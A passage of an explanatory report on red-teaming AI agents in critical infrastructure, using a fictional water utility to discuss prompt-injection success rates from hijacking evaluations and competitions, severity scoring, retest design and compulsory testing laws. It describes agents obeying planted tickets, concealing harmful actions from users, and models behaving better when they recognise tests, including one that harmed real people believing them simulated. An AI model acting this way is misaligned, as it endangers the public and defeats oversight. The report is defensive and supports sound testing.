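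Larkmere avoids most of this trouble because it judges whether the planted ticket succeeded by the simulated chlorine level, which needs no interpretation. It should still record near-misses, such as an agent that copies the attacker's claim into a ticket summary but proposes no setting.

### The agent-hijacking tests of January 2025

Tests by the US AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, showed how much a result depends on the effort put into the attack. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the tests, which used an agent running on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model is long out of date, but the lesson about method still applies.

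The agent worked in AgentDojo, a public test framework with simulated office, travel, chat and banking tools. In each scenario it received a legitimate task and came across data containing a malicious instruction. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from the US and UK institutes then developed new attacks for this model, practicing on some of the office tasks and testing on others. Their strongest attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked with the travel, chat and banking tools, although the team had not designed them for those tools.

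Next, the institute took five malicious tasks and tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. The rate was only 80% because some attacks failed all 25 times.

The mildest of the five tasks was sending a harmless email, and the worst was stealing files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. An average success rate counts all five equally, so the institute recommended looking at each task separately. An operator should do the same, since a low success rate on the worst task may matter more than a high one on the mildest.

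### Public competitions in 2025 and 2026

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AISI ran what was then the largest public red-teaming competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). A successor, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), also required the agent's final answer to hide the attack from its user.

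| | 2025 competition | Successor, reported in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| What counted as success | The agent broke its stated policy | The agent took the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, concealed it |

In 2025, participants got every model to break its rules on every type of behaviour they targeted. Attacks typed directly into the chat worked 5.7% of the time, while those hidden in data that the agent read, as with a planted ticket, worked 27.1% of the time. When the organisers later replayed a selection of the best attacks, most models broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 tries.

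In the successor, success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5%, an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 140 independent attempts. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

The lower rates don't prove that agents became safer between the competitions, because the successor had a stricter definition of success, different scenarios and a different way of counting. In 2025 the organisers divided successes by user sessions, which gave an overall rate of 12.7%, but dividing the 62,000 successes by 1.8 million attempts gives about 3.4%. The successor's participants also knew more than a typical attacker would, including the agent's earlier conversation and the exact action they had to trigger.

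CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks which beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but that the reverse was not true. A red team could therefore start with attacks that have beaten the more robust models.

Gray Swan was still running rounds of the successor in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In October, it relaunched its contest platform for AI agents with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

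Newer research also uses AI as the attacker. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used eight teams of two AI agents to attack models including Gemini 4 Argon, and measured the share of scenarios in which the first *k* adaptive attempts all failed. This measure is more useful to an operator than an average over attempts, because it shows which harmful actions a persistent attacker could eventually trigger.

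### Measures for the control room

A success rate describes the agent. Larkmere's managers also need to know how the rest of the plant responds, so the red team should time three stages on the training simulator:

- **Time to detect** runs from the moment the false correction takes effect until somebody at Larkmere recognises that something is wrong. An alarm that everyone ignores doesn't stop this clock.
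- **Time to contain** runs from then until the attacker can no longer influence the dose, for instance because staff have disconnected the agent and cancelled the correction.
- **Time to return to manual control** runs from containment until a person is setting the pump and a hand test shows safe water.

The sum of these is how long the town receives underdosed water. If a shift never notices the attack, the testers should record a failed detection, because leaving that shift out would make the average look better than the staff's actual performance.

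The physical consequence is how far the chlorine falls and for how long. Larkmere could combine everything in a severity score:

severity = chance that the attack gets through × weight for the chlorine level × hours of unsafe water

Suppose the agent obeys 2% of planted tickets and the shift operator approves one in four of the resulting proposals. Each ticket then has a 0.5% chance of getting through, and 50 independent tickets have a 22% chance that at least one does. The chlorine residual falls to 0.4 mg/L, which Larkmere gives a weight of 1. Anything below 0.2 mg/L gets a weight of 3. In the worst case, nobody notices until the next hand test, eight hours later. Containment takes 10 minutes and the return to safe manual dosing takes another 50, for a total of nine hours. These times and weights are fictional, as is the town.

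| Case | Chance | Weight | Hours | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted ticket, 50 tries | 22% | 1 | 9 | 2.0 |
| Same attack, after retraining halves the agent's obedience | 12% | 1 | 9 | 1.1 |
| Same attack, after a separate meter cuts detection to 10 minutes | 22% | 1 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Forged supplier notice, one try, residual 0.15 mg/L | 5% | 3 | 9 | 1.4 |

The separate meter helps more than retraining, even though it leaves the agent as easy to fool as before. It also brings the unsafe period below the two hours in Larkmere's definition of harm. If the report had given only the attack success rate, retraining would have looked like the better repair to the managers.

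The score assumes that the attacker already has the access stated in the scenario, so the managers have to judge separately how likely that is. Multiplying also means that a terrible consequence can score low if its probability is very low, so Larkmere should fix any demonstrated route to its defined harm, however low the score. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) describes proposals to include severity in the success rate itself. That would be worse for an operator, because the managers need to see whether a bad score comes from the model, the staff or the plant.

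### When a model suspects a test

Some AI models seem to behave better when they detect that they are being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested, and decreased when they added it.

AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for the previous model, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. The model disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so searching the transcripts for phrases like "this looks like a test" would miss most cases. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues wrote in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

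Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to find out whether it does by examining models' internal workings. Awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

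For Larkmere, this means that a pass mark of "no successes in 300" can be much weaker than it looks. Suppose the agent recognises 80% of the 300 test tickets as tests and never obeys them, but treats the rest as ordinary work. Only the other 60 then test how it behaves in normal use. If no attack succeeds, the upper bound on the attack success rate in normal use is about 5% instead of 1%, and getting back to 1% would take about 1,500 test tickets in total. The 80% figure comes from laboratory tests of one model, so this is only an illustration.

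Suspecting a simulation can also make a model behave worse, as when Mythos 5 attacked real people after reasoning that they were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning shows it thought the situation was simulated. So if the agent harms the simulated town, Larkmere shouldn't excuse it just because it may have known the town wasn't real.

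The red team can partly check for this effect by putting a harmless hidden instruction, such as one to add a certain word to the summary, into both the test tickets and the ordinary live queue. If the agent follows it more often in the live queue, the test is probably making the agent more careful. Limits on permissions don't have this problem, because they hold whether or not the agent treats a ticket as a test.

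### Who can repair what

Larkmere can make many of the repairs itself, such as showing the uncorrected reading on the approval screen, but it can't retrain the model. For that it has to ask the AI supplier, which may have to ask the model's developer. To reproduce the failure, they will need the exact text of the ticket, the model version and settings, and the number of attempts and successes. A report that the agent "once obeyed a ticket" gives them little to work with.

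Government testers already send findings to developers. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* states that companies use AISI's results to strengthen their models' safeguards. In the US, Gold Eagle could pass on a report of a flaw in ordinary software, but it is better to contact the supplier first when the flaw is in the model itself.

Even then, Larkmere should begin with its own repairs. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, adding a warning to the agent's instructions lowered the success rate of a single attempt from 50.9% to 45.4%. After ten attempts, the rate was 99.5% with the warning and 99.8% without it. One monitor outside the model let through 7.7% of attacks after ten attempts.

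The managers should also ask for numbers if the supplier says an update has helped. Kaur calculates that it takes roughly 3,700 trials on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%. A supplier can run that many trials, though few utilities could.

### Restrictions while the repair is under way

A supplier may need weeks or months to repair the agent, and Larkmere can't leave it as it is in the meantime. On the day of the finding, the managers could limit it to summarising tickets and have a person check every meter correction. They should record which manager is responsible for the restriction and what has to happen before it ends. An end date alone isn't enough, because the repair may not be finished by then.

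After its own incident, AISI similarly paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to live monitoring, tighter controls on internet access and a review of its test design. About two months later, it had made these changes and could resume most of its evaluations, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026).

### Keeping the report confidential

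A good red-team report is also a set of instructions for attacking the plant, so Larkmere should restrict the full version and the working tickets to the control team and the few engineers who need them. Other staff can work from a repair list without the attack text, and the town council can get a short summary of the risk and cost. The supplier should receive the attacks on its own product but no map of the plant's network. Dziemian and colleagues divided their data similarly. Each AI company received the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones, and only the UK and US government institutes received everything.

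The report must also be kept out of every folder the agent can read, because it contains hidden instructions that are known to work. An agent searching such a folder for advice on chlorine meters could find one of them and obey it.

As a public body, Larkmere may have to answer requests for its records. Many states exempt assessments of security weaknesses, but the town's lawyer should check whether Larkmere's state does before the test begins. Under the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, CISA runs a programme that shields information that operators submit voluntarily from federal and state public-records requests, if the submission meets the programme's conditions. This protection covers the copy the government receives but doesn't automatically extend to the original in Larkmere's files.

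### Why a retest needs new attacks

The retest should start by replaying the old attack many times. If a ticket fooled the agent 2% of the time, it must fail in 149 independent trials in a row to show with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen below 2%. Even then, the result covers only that ticket. The model in the January 2025 tests resisted older attacks much better than its predecessor had, but new attacks succeeded 81% of the time.

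Training on more examples doesn't necessarily help either. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment with two automated attack tools and a small language model. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three attacks that neither had been trained on. In the worst case, attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time against the copy trained on the larger collection, compared with 27.5% against the other.

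That was 19 tasks against 11, out of 40. The 40 were chosen because they were known weak spots, so the exact gap means little. But the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups the researchers tried. They think the tools kept rewording a few tricks that worked, so the model learned to resist those and little else.

The researchers then built a system that rewards an attack tool for finding new techniques. Ordinary attacks on models trained with this system succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their instructions over about 250 tries still exploited up to 10% of the 40 weak spots.

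Larkmere should therefore set some attacks aside before it sends anything to the supplier, so that nobody can train the model on them. For the retest, it should bring in a tester who has not seen the first round and ask for different techniques as well as different wording. Many of the tickets should be ordinary, because an agent that gives up whenever a ticket looks slightly odd can pass an attack test without doing its job.

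If the new attacks get through, the restriction stays in place. After a second failed repair, the managers should consider making it permanent.

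## Compulsory testing schemes already in force

Larkmere's managers chose to test their AI and could have ignored the results, but some operators have no such choice. The strictest rules apply to large financial firms in the EU, which must have professional attackers test their live systems about every three years. US rules for pipelines, railways, electricity, ports and New York's financial companies are less strict. All require some kind of security assessment and two require a penetration test, but none requires a red-team test. Hardly any of these rules mention AI, but most cover it as they do other software.

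### Europe's threat-led tests

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025. It requires two levels of testing.

At the first level, every financial firm except the very smallest must test all the systems that support its critical or important functions at least once a year. The firm picks "appropriate" tests from a list that includes questionnaires, software scans and penetration tests, so it may be able to comply without running a simulated attack. Its own employees can do the testing if they are independent of what they test.

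At the second level, selected firms must undergo a threat-led penetration test, which is a form of red teaming, at least every three years, though the authority can ask for a longer or shorter interval. Testers attack live systems without the defenders' knowledge, using scenarios based on intelligence about real attackers.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains the detailed rules. They follow TIBER-EU, a method that the European Central Bank (ECB) and the EU's national central banks published in 2018. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) explains that the law sets out what a firm must do and that TIBER-EU, which is not binding, describes how to do it.

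### Who gets tested, and who attacks

Selection depends mostly on size. Banks qualify if regulators have classed them as systemically important. A payment company qualifies if it handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. The largest insurers and trading venues qualify too, as do all central securities depositories, which keep the records of who owns shares and bonds. The authority can excuse a firm whose risks don't justify a test. It can also add a firm after considering, among other things, how complex the firm's computer systems are and how much the firm depends on them. Heavy use of AI could count here, but it is not a separate criterion.

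The firm proposes which functions to test, and both its board and the authority must approve the scope. An outside company then spends about four weeks studying who might attack the firm and what they could find out about it. The head of the firm's control team chooses at least three of the scenarios this company proposes. At most one may be based on a possible future threat instead of a known one, so a bank that wants to test its AI against an attack no criminal group is known to use would have to use that one scenario for it.

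An external red team must have a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. Together they must have worked on at least five earlier penetration or red-team tests, and they need insurance and references from previous work. With the authority's approval, a firm may use its own staff as testers, but it must hire outsiders for every third test. The largest banks, which the ECB supervises directly, must always use outsiders.

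The European Commission's list of skills the team should have includes exploit development, physical break-ins and social engineering (tricking staff), but not attacking AI. A firm can add a specialist who knows how to hijack a language model, though a team without one would still qualify.

### Twelve weeks on live systems

The attack lasts at least 12 weeks, and the testers report weekly to the control team and the authority. They pursue "flags", which are agreed objectives inside the firm's systems. As with CISA's red teams, they might never interact with the AI unless a flag requires it. One such flag would be getting a fraud-detection model to approve a payment it should block.

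If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a password or access to an internal network. This keeps them from spending weeks on the first barrier and leaving everything behind it untested. A leg-up would also suit a test of an AI assistant, because the control team could place the testers' document in the queue that the assistant reads.

The control team must keep the test secret from the defenders. If staff detect the attack, the team proposes a way to continue without revealing that it is a test, and the authority must approve it. The head of the control team can suspend the attack if it threatens to damage data or disrupt services. The testers and defenders can then finish the exercise together, but only as a last resort.

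### What the supervisor sees

The authority takes part throughout. It assigns a test manager and at least one alternate, who review the intelligence report and the attack plan before the testers may act on them. The authority can also stop a firm from hiring testers who don't meet the requirements.

After the attack, the testers have four weeks to write their report. The defenders have ten weeks to write theirs and replay the attack with the testers. Once the authority has accepted both reports, the firm has eight weeks to submit a summary and a remediation plan. If the firm takes the full six months allowed for agreeing the scope, the process lasts about 60 weeks, plus the time the authority needs for its approvals. By then the AI supplier may have replaced the model that the testers attacked.

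The remediation plan must give the root cause of each finding, the proposed repair and its expected completion date, the staff responsible, and the risk of doing nothing. The rules set no common deadline for repairs and don't require the red team to check them. DORA requires firms to have their own methods for confirming that they have "fully addressed" every weakness. That standard is workable for a missing patch, but the testing rules leave unclear whether a bank has complied if it reduces the share of hidden instructions its assistant obeys from 2% to 0.5%.

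At the end, the authority issues an attestation that the firm carried out the test properly. A bank can receive one even if its defences failed in every scenario. The ECB can refuse the attestation or require a repeat, for example if the bank breaches the secrecy of the test. A voluntary test doesn't count towards the legal requirement.

The bank's regular supervisory team assesses the findings and the remediation plan. But the European Commission strongly encourages authorities to keep test managers out of the supervision of the same firm while the test is running. This is sensible, because firms would have a good reason to propose an easy scope if a successful attack led straight to a fine.

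Each EU country sets its own penalties for breaking the rules. These penalties must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and regulators must be able to name the offender publicly and act against individual board members.

### How suppliers are drawn in

Larkmere would have had to ask its AI supplier for permission to test. An EU bank is in a stronger position because DORA requires contracts for critical or important functions to oblige the supplier to take part in threat-led tests. The bank must make sure the supplier takes part, and it remains responsible for complying with DORA.

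A supplier may reasonably object that an attack on its systems could affect other customers. In that case several financial firms can agree to a pooled test. The supplier hires an external tester, one of the firms directs the work, and the result counts for all of them. At least one scenario must include the supplier's own systems.

A pooled test would suit an AI product that dozens of banks use, because the testers could spend far more time on it than any one bank would pay for. But DORA allows pooling only if the firms reasonably expect an ordinary test to harm the service or the confidentiality of data for customers outside DORA's scope. The ECB expects to use pooled tests only in exceptional cases, when a bank proposes one and the supplier is willing.

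European regulators also directly oversee the most important technology suppliers, including how those suppliers test their systems. The first list of these suppliers, from November 2025, named 19 companies. It included the big cloud hosts but no company whose main business was developing AI models.

### The Bank of England's CBEST

The UK has run a similar scheme, CBEST, since 2014. Under the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a test takes place when the regulator requests one as part of normal supervision, when the firm asks for one, or when an incident prompts the regulator to request one. The guide sets no fixed interval, so the regulator can call for a test soon after a bank puts an important AI system into use, but a bank that attracts little attention could go a long time without one.

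The regulator also has more influence over what is tested than it does under DORA. It identifies the important business services to test, and the firm then proposes the systems behind them. Tests run on live systems unless there is a legal or ethical obstacle. Planners must always consider attacks by a malicious insider and attacks through a supplier, either of which could reach a bank's AI.

An average test takes 9 to 12 months, including about 14 weeks for the attack. The firm hires two kinds of provider, one for intelligence and one for the attack, and both must be accredited by the Bank of England. The providers must report the firm if they suspect it of manipulating the test, for instance by leaving vulnerable systems out of the scope or warning the defenders. The firm must report providers who manipulate the process or use unqualified staff. The providers' duty to report the firm is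 useful because the firm pays them and might hire them again, but DORA's testing rules have no equivalent.

If the intelligence provider finds a serious flaw before the attack begins, the firm may repair it immediately. The testers can then simulate the flaw during the attack, so that they aren't penalised for reporting it. Simulating a flaw in a learned model would be harder unless the firm had kept a copy of the old version.

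The regulator can ask for every draft and final document, although the firm removes personal information and technical details such as network addresses. The regulator then supervises the repairs and periodically publishes lessons without naming firms. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), the latest of these reports, adds no new regulatory expectations. CBEST has no fines of its own, but the regulators running it have broad powers over the firms they supervise.

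### Pipelines and railways

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began issuing cybersecurity directives to pipeline companies after a ransomware attack shut down Colonial Pipeline in May 2021. Under the version that TSA (2023) announced, an operator must submit an assessment plan for approval each year and report the results of the previous year's assessments. The assessments must cover all of the operator's security measures over three years. The operator must also hold a yearly exercise that tests at least two objectives of its incident response plan.

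The directive lists penetration testing and red teaming as examples of methods the plan can include. It doesn't require a full red-team test, and the operator can use its own staff. It specifies only one assessment method in detail, a review of the network's design every two years.

About 100 operators respond to TSA's pipeline cybersecurity requirements each year, and TSA estimates that the work takes them 80,231 hours, or roughly 800 hours each, including paperwork, according to PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA*. A DORA test needs at least three attackers for at least 12 weeks, which would take about 1,440 hours if they worked full time, not counting the time to write plans and reports.

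FreightWaves' *TSA mandates new cybersecurity guidelines for railroads* describes a similar 2022 directive for rail, which requires a programme to test and audit security measures and to find and resolve vulnerabilities. Here too, the operator can comply without hiring a red team.

TSA issues these directives for limited periods. *Security Directive 1580/82-2022-01C* (2024), for example, came out in July 2024 and expired in May 2025. These short terms let the agency add AI fairly quickly if it wants to. For now, the directives cover an AI system only if it is part of a "critical cyber system", TSA's term for one whose compromise could disrupt operations. A model that detects pipeline leaks might well qualify, but an assistant that answers engineers' questions might not. In November 2024, TSA proposed a permanent regulation to replace the directives.

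### Electricity

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding security standards for the bulk power system, meaning large power stations and high-voltage lines, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. Under one of these standards, CIP-010, operators must carry out a vulnerability assessment, which can be done on paper, at least every 15 months for systems whose failure would have a medium or high impact on the grid.

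High-impact systems, mostly in major control centres, also need an active assessment at least every 36 months where this is technically feasible. Staff must examine actual equipment, either in a test environment or carefully on the live system, but they do not have to try to break into it. If they use a test environment, they must record how it differs from the live system. They must also carry out an active assessment before connecting most new equipment.

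The standards don't name AI, and their definitions leave much of it out. They mainly cover equipment whose failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. The Californian assistant that checks maintenance requests probably falls outside them, since engineers usually handle these requests well ahead of the work. An attacker who got two lines approved for shutdown on the same afternoon could cause a serious problem even if the shutdown were a month away.

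Fines can exceed $1.5 million per violation per day, which makes this one of the most heavily enforced schemes in the United States. But a utility can comply fully without learning whether its defenders would notice an attack.

### Ports and New York's financial firms

The Coast Guard's cybersecurity rule took effect in July 2025. It covers US-flagged ships, port facilities and offshore installations that already need a federal security plan. Their owners or operators must complete a penetration test when they renew that plan, normally every five years, and list in their security assessment the vulnerabilities the test finds. The rule also requires a yearly cybersecurity assessment and at least two drills a year. It doesn't require outside testers and doesn't mention AI, even though some ports use AI to schedule cranes and trucks.

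New York's Department of Financial Services requires banks, insurers and other companies that it licenses to have a penetration test at least once a year, from both inside and outside their networks. Qualified employees can do the testing. Small firms are exempt. Every April, the chief executive and the head of security must certify that the company complied during the previous year or admit that it didn't. The department can inspect the records, and it has imposed multimillion-dollar penalties for violations of its cybersecurity rules.

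In October 2024 the department published guidance on AI. Much of it concerns attacks carried out with AI, such as fake voices and videos that trick employees into sending money. It also covers the data that companies expose through their own AI systems, and their dependence on suppliers. The guidance explains how existing requirements apply to these risks but adds no new ones, so a company doesn't have to include prompt injection in its annual test.

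Larkmere falls under none of these schemes. If it serves more than 3,300 people, a 2018 federal law requires it to assess its risks every five years, including risks to its electronic and automated systems. The utility certifies to the Environmental Protection Agency that it has done this, but does not send the assessment itself.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is more specific about attacks on AI. It classes a system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must make such a system resilient to errors, faults and attempts by outsiders to change how it behaves.

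The Act requires the developer to guard, where appropriate, against several kinds of attack, including poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained models and inputs designed to cause mistakes, which would seem to include prompt injection. The developer must test the system before selling it, against measures and thresholds set in advance. For AI used in infrastructure, the developer can certify its own compliance without an outside assessor.

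The Act doesn't explicitly require red teaming for these systems. It requires developers to adversarially test the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as posing systemic risk. A European utility's maintenance assistant could therefore run on a model that the developer had to red-team, although nobody had to red-team the assistant itself.

The Act is also unclear about what counts as a safety component. Its definition includes parts whose failure endangers people's health, which would cover a controller like Larkmere's that doses drinking water. However, its introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure as parts that protect people or equipment and that the system doesn't need in order to function. Larkmere's alarm fits that description, but its controller arguably doesn't, because the plant needs it to set the dose. A narrow reading would therefore exclude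 the controller, even though a wrong dose could harm people.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Systems already in use by the start date are generally exempt unless someone significantly changes their design afterwards. A waterworks that installs an AI controller shortly before the deadline could therefore run it for years without its developer having to meet the duties. A developer that breaches the duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies.

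### Montana's law

Montana passed its Right to Compute Act in 2025, mainly to limit the state's power to restrict computing. The act also requires anyone who deploys AI that wholly or partly controls critical infrastructure to write a reasonable risk management policy. The policy must consider a recognised framework, such as the one published by NIST, the US standards agency. A plan written to satisfy federal requirements also counts.

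The deployer can write the policy after putting the system into use. The law requires no test and no state approval, so an operator could comply by writing a good policy for an AI system that nobody has red-teamed. A 2024 California law instead directs the state's emergency services office to analyse the threats that generative AI poses to California's infrastructure, and it doesn't require operators to test anything.

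### The schemes compared

In the table, "assessment" means that an operator can comply without anyone trying to break in.

| Who is covered | Type of test | Legal interval | Independence of testers | What the regulator gets | Penalty | AI named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected large EU financial firms (DORA) | Red-team test on live systems | At least every 3 years, unless the authority changes it | External for the largest banks; others need outsiders every third test | Approval of the plans, weekly updates, summary and remediation plan | Set by each EU country | No |
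| EU financial firms except the smallest (DORA) | Tests the firm considers appropriate | Yearly | Internal or external, but independent | Access to records | Set by each EU country | No |
| UK financial firms selected by regulators (CBEST) | Red-team test on live systems | None fixed | External and accredited | Reports, and supervision of repairs | None specific to CBEST | No |
| Designated US pipelines (TSA) | Assessment | Yearly plan; all measures within 3 years | No outside tester required | Approval of the plan, yearly results | Civil fines | No |
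| Designated US railways (TSA) | Assessment and audit | Set through the assessment programme | No outside tester required | The operator's plans and results | Civil fines | No |
| Medium- and high-impact grid systems (NERC) | Assessment | 15 months; active assessment every 36 months for high-impact systems | No outside tester required | Audit of the records | More than $1.5 million per violation per day at most | No |
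| US ports, ships and offshore sites with federal security plans (Coast Guard) | Penetration test | At plan renewal, normally every 5 years | No outside tester required | Confirmation of the test and the vulnerabilities found | Civil fines, limits on operations | No |
| Financial firms licensed in New York, except small ones | Penetration test | Yearly | Qualified internal or external testers | Yearly certification, access to records | Fines | Only in guidance |
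| US water systems serving more than 3,300 people | Assessment | Every 5 years | No outside assessor required | A certificate, without the assessment | Civil fines | No |
| Developers of AI safety components for EU infrastructure (AI Act, from December 2027) | Testing by the developer; no explicit red-team test | Before sale or first use, with monitoring afterwards | Developer can certify itself | Technical records on request | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Yes |
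| Deployers of AI that controls infrastructure in Montana | None; a written risk policy | None | Not applicable | No routine submission | None specified | Yes |

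## How often to test

Most testing intervals set by law run from one to five years, and an AI system can change many times between tests. An operator can test on a fixed schedule, test whenever the system changes, or run automated attacks continuously and bring in human testers periodically.

### Calendar, change or continuous

A fixed calendar is easy to budget for, and it is easy to enforce because anyone can see when a test is late. But the test dates are unrelated to when flaws appear. If Larkmere tests its maintenance agent every January and the supplier replaces the language model in February, the utility relies for eleven months on a report about a model it no longer uses.

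Testing after changes focuses effort where new flaws are likely. But the operator has to learn of the change, and someone has to decide whether it is big enough to require a test. That person may also want the update to go live. If a system never changed, it would not be tested again, even as attackers learned new methods.

The payment-card industry combined scheduled tests with tests triggered by system changes years ago. *Penetration Testing and Legacy Systems* (2024) cites version 3.2.1 of the industry's security standard, which called for a penetration test at least once a year or whenever a company significantly modified its systems. How often a company had to test beyond the annual minimum therefore depended on which changes counted as significant.

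In continuous testing, software attacks a copy of the AI every night or every week. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends building such attacks into developers' release process, since attackers already use generative models to search for weaknesses. Human testers are still necessary. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends automated attacks for breadth and human adversaries for depth. Software also can't test how a night shift responds to a forged supplier notice, and staff who received a fake one every night would soon stop treating such notices as real.

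The simplest kind of continuous testing replays a list of old attacks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to turn every attack that a red team discovers into an automated test, and to release a new version only if it passes all of them. Replay is good at catching old failures that return, but it can't find new kinds of attack. *CART* (2026) compared replay with a system that uses each result to choose the next attack. The adaptive system found more failures in every model on which the two were compared, and its advantage was greatest in tests of agents. The model that wrote the most effective attacks wasn't necessarily the best at judging them, so an operator may need a different model for each job.

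For a language-model agent, continuous testing with periodic human-led tests is probably the best of the three rules. A small model inside a pump controller that nobody updates for years needs less testing. Scheduled tests, plus extra tests after a few specified events, would be enough.

### Changes that should trigger a test

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes running a fixed set of tests automatically after any of four changes: a new model version or supplier, new prompt templates, a new way of ranking retrieved documents, or a major update to the documents themselves. An operator with physical equipment also needs to run the tests when its AI is given more control over that equipment.

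| Change | How it can undo an earlier result | A suitable test at Larkmere |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Attacks that used to fail may now work | Replay the stored tickets many times, then try new attacks |
| New tool or permission | An attack that already works can do more damage | Log in with the agent's account and try every forbidden action |
| Retraining of the controller or alarm | The new training data may include attacks labelled as normal | Feed the same false meter readings to the old and new versions and compare what they miss |
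| New data source | More people can influence what the AI reads | Plant a harmless instruction in the source and see whether the agent follows it |
| New instructions or retrieval settings | The agent may see different text or give it more weight | Replay the stored tickets |
| Newly published attack | More people know how to exploit a flaw that was already there | Try the attack on the offline copy within days |

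Larger changes should get more extensive tests. Checking one new permission might take an afternoon, while testing a new language model should take several days. If every change required a full red-team exercise, staff would have a good reason to postpone updates or describe them as minor.

Published attacks are the easiest trigger to miss, because nothing at the plant has changed and no supplier has sent a notice. Larkmere has to make someone responsible for watching for them.

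### How often suppliers change models

Operators can test an AI system after each change only if they know about the change. *AgentAssay* (2026) opens with an example, using illustrative percentages, of an AI agent that sends 93% of customer-support tickets to the right place on Monday but only 71% by Wednesday, after the model's provider silently updates it. The company finds out only when customers complain. The paper calls this kind of problem a "daily reality" for engineering teams.

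There seems to be no public count of how often AI suppliers change the models behind their products. Named releases give a rough minimum. AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July 2026, and Anthropic published an audit of Mythos 5.2 before the end of that year. Suppliers can also change an agent's instructions or filters without changing the model's name.

Larkmere can count the supplier's changes itself. Its contract can require the supplier to announce and log every change, and running the same 300 planted tickets each week can reveal some of the changes that the supplier doesn't announce. If the agent went from obeying 2% of the planted tickets to obeying 10%, successful attacks would rise from about 6 to about 30, which is hard to miss. A rise to 3% would mean about 9 successes, which could easily be chance.

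### A simple model of the interval

Testing more often costs more but leaves flaws open for less time. Suppose a test costs *C*, flaws arise at a rate of *r* a year, each open flaw causes an expected loss of *L* a year, and tests take place every *T* years. *L* accounts for the chance that nobody exploits the flaw. For now, assume that a test finds every open flaw and that the operator repairs them all immediately.

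Tests then cost *C*/*T* a year. A flaw can arise at any time between two tests, so on average it stays open for half the interval. *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, an engineering textbook, uses the same approximation for equipment that fails without anyone noticing. The total is:

yearly cost = *C*/*T* + *rLT*/2

This is lowest when the two parts are equal, which happens at *T* = √(2*C*/(*rL*)).

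For a large operator with *C* = $200,000, *r* = 4 and *L* = $400,000, the best interval is √(400,000/1,600,000), or half a year. These inputs are made up for illustration.

| Interval | Yearly cost of tests | Yearly cost of open flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $2.40 million | $0.07 million | About $2.5 million |
| 6 months | $0.40 million | $0.40 million | $0.8 million |
| 1 year | $0.20 million | $0.80 million | $1.0 million |
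| 3 years | $0.07 million | $2.40 million | About $2.5 million |

Testing every month is as wasteful here as testing every three years, but any interval from four to nine months costs at most about 8% more than the minimum. This margin matters because nobody knows *r* or *L* precisely. An operator whose estimate of *L* is four times too high or too low will choose an interval that is off by a factor of two and pay 25% more than the minimum.

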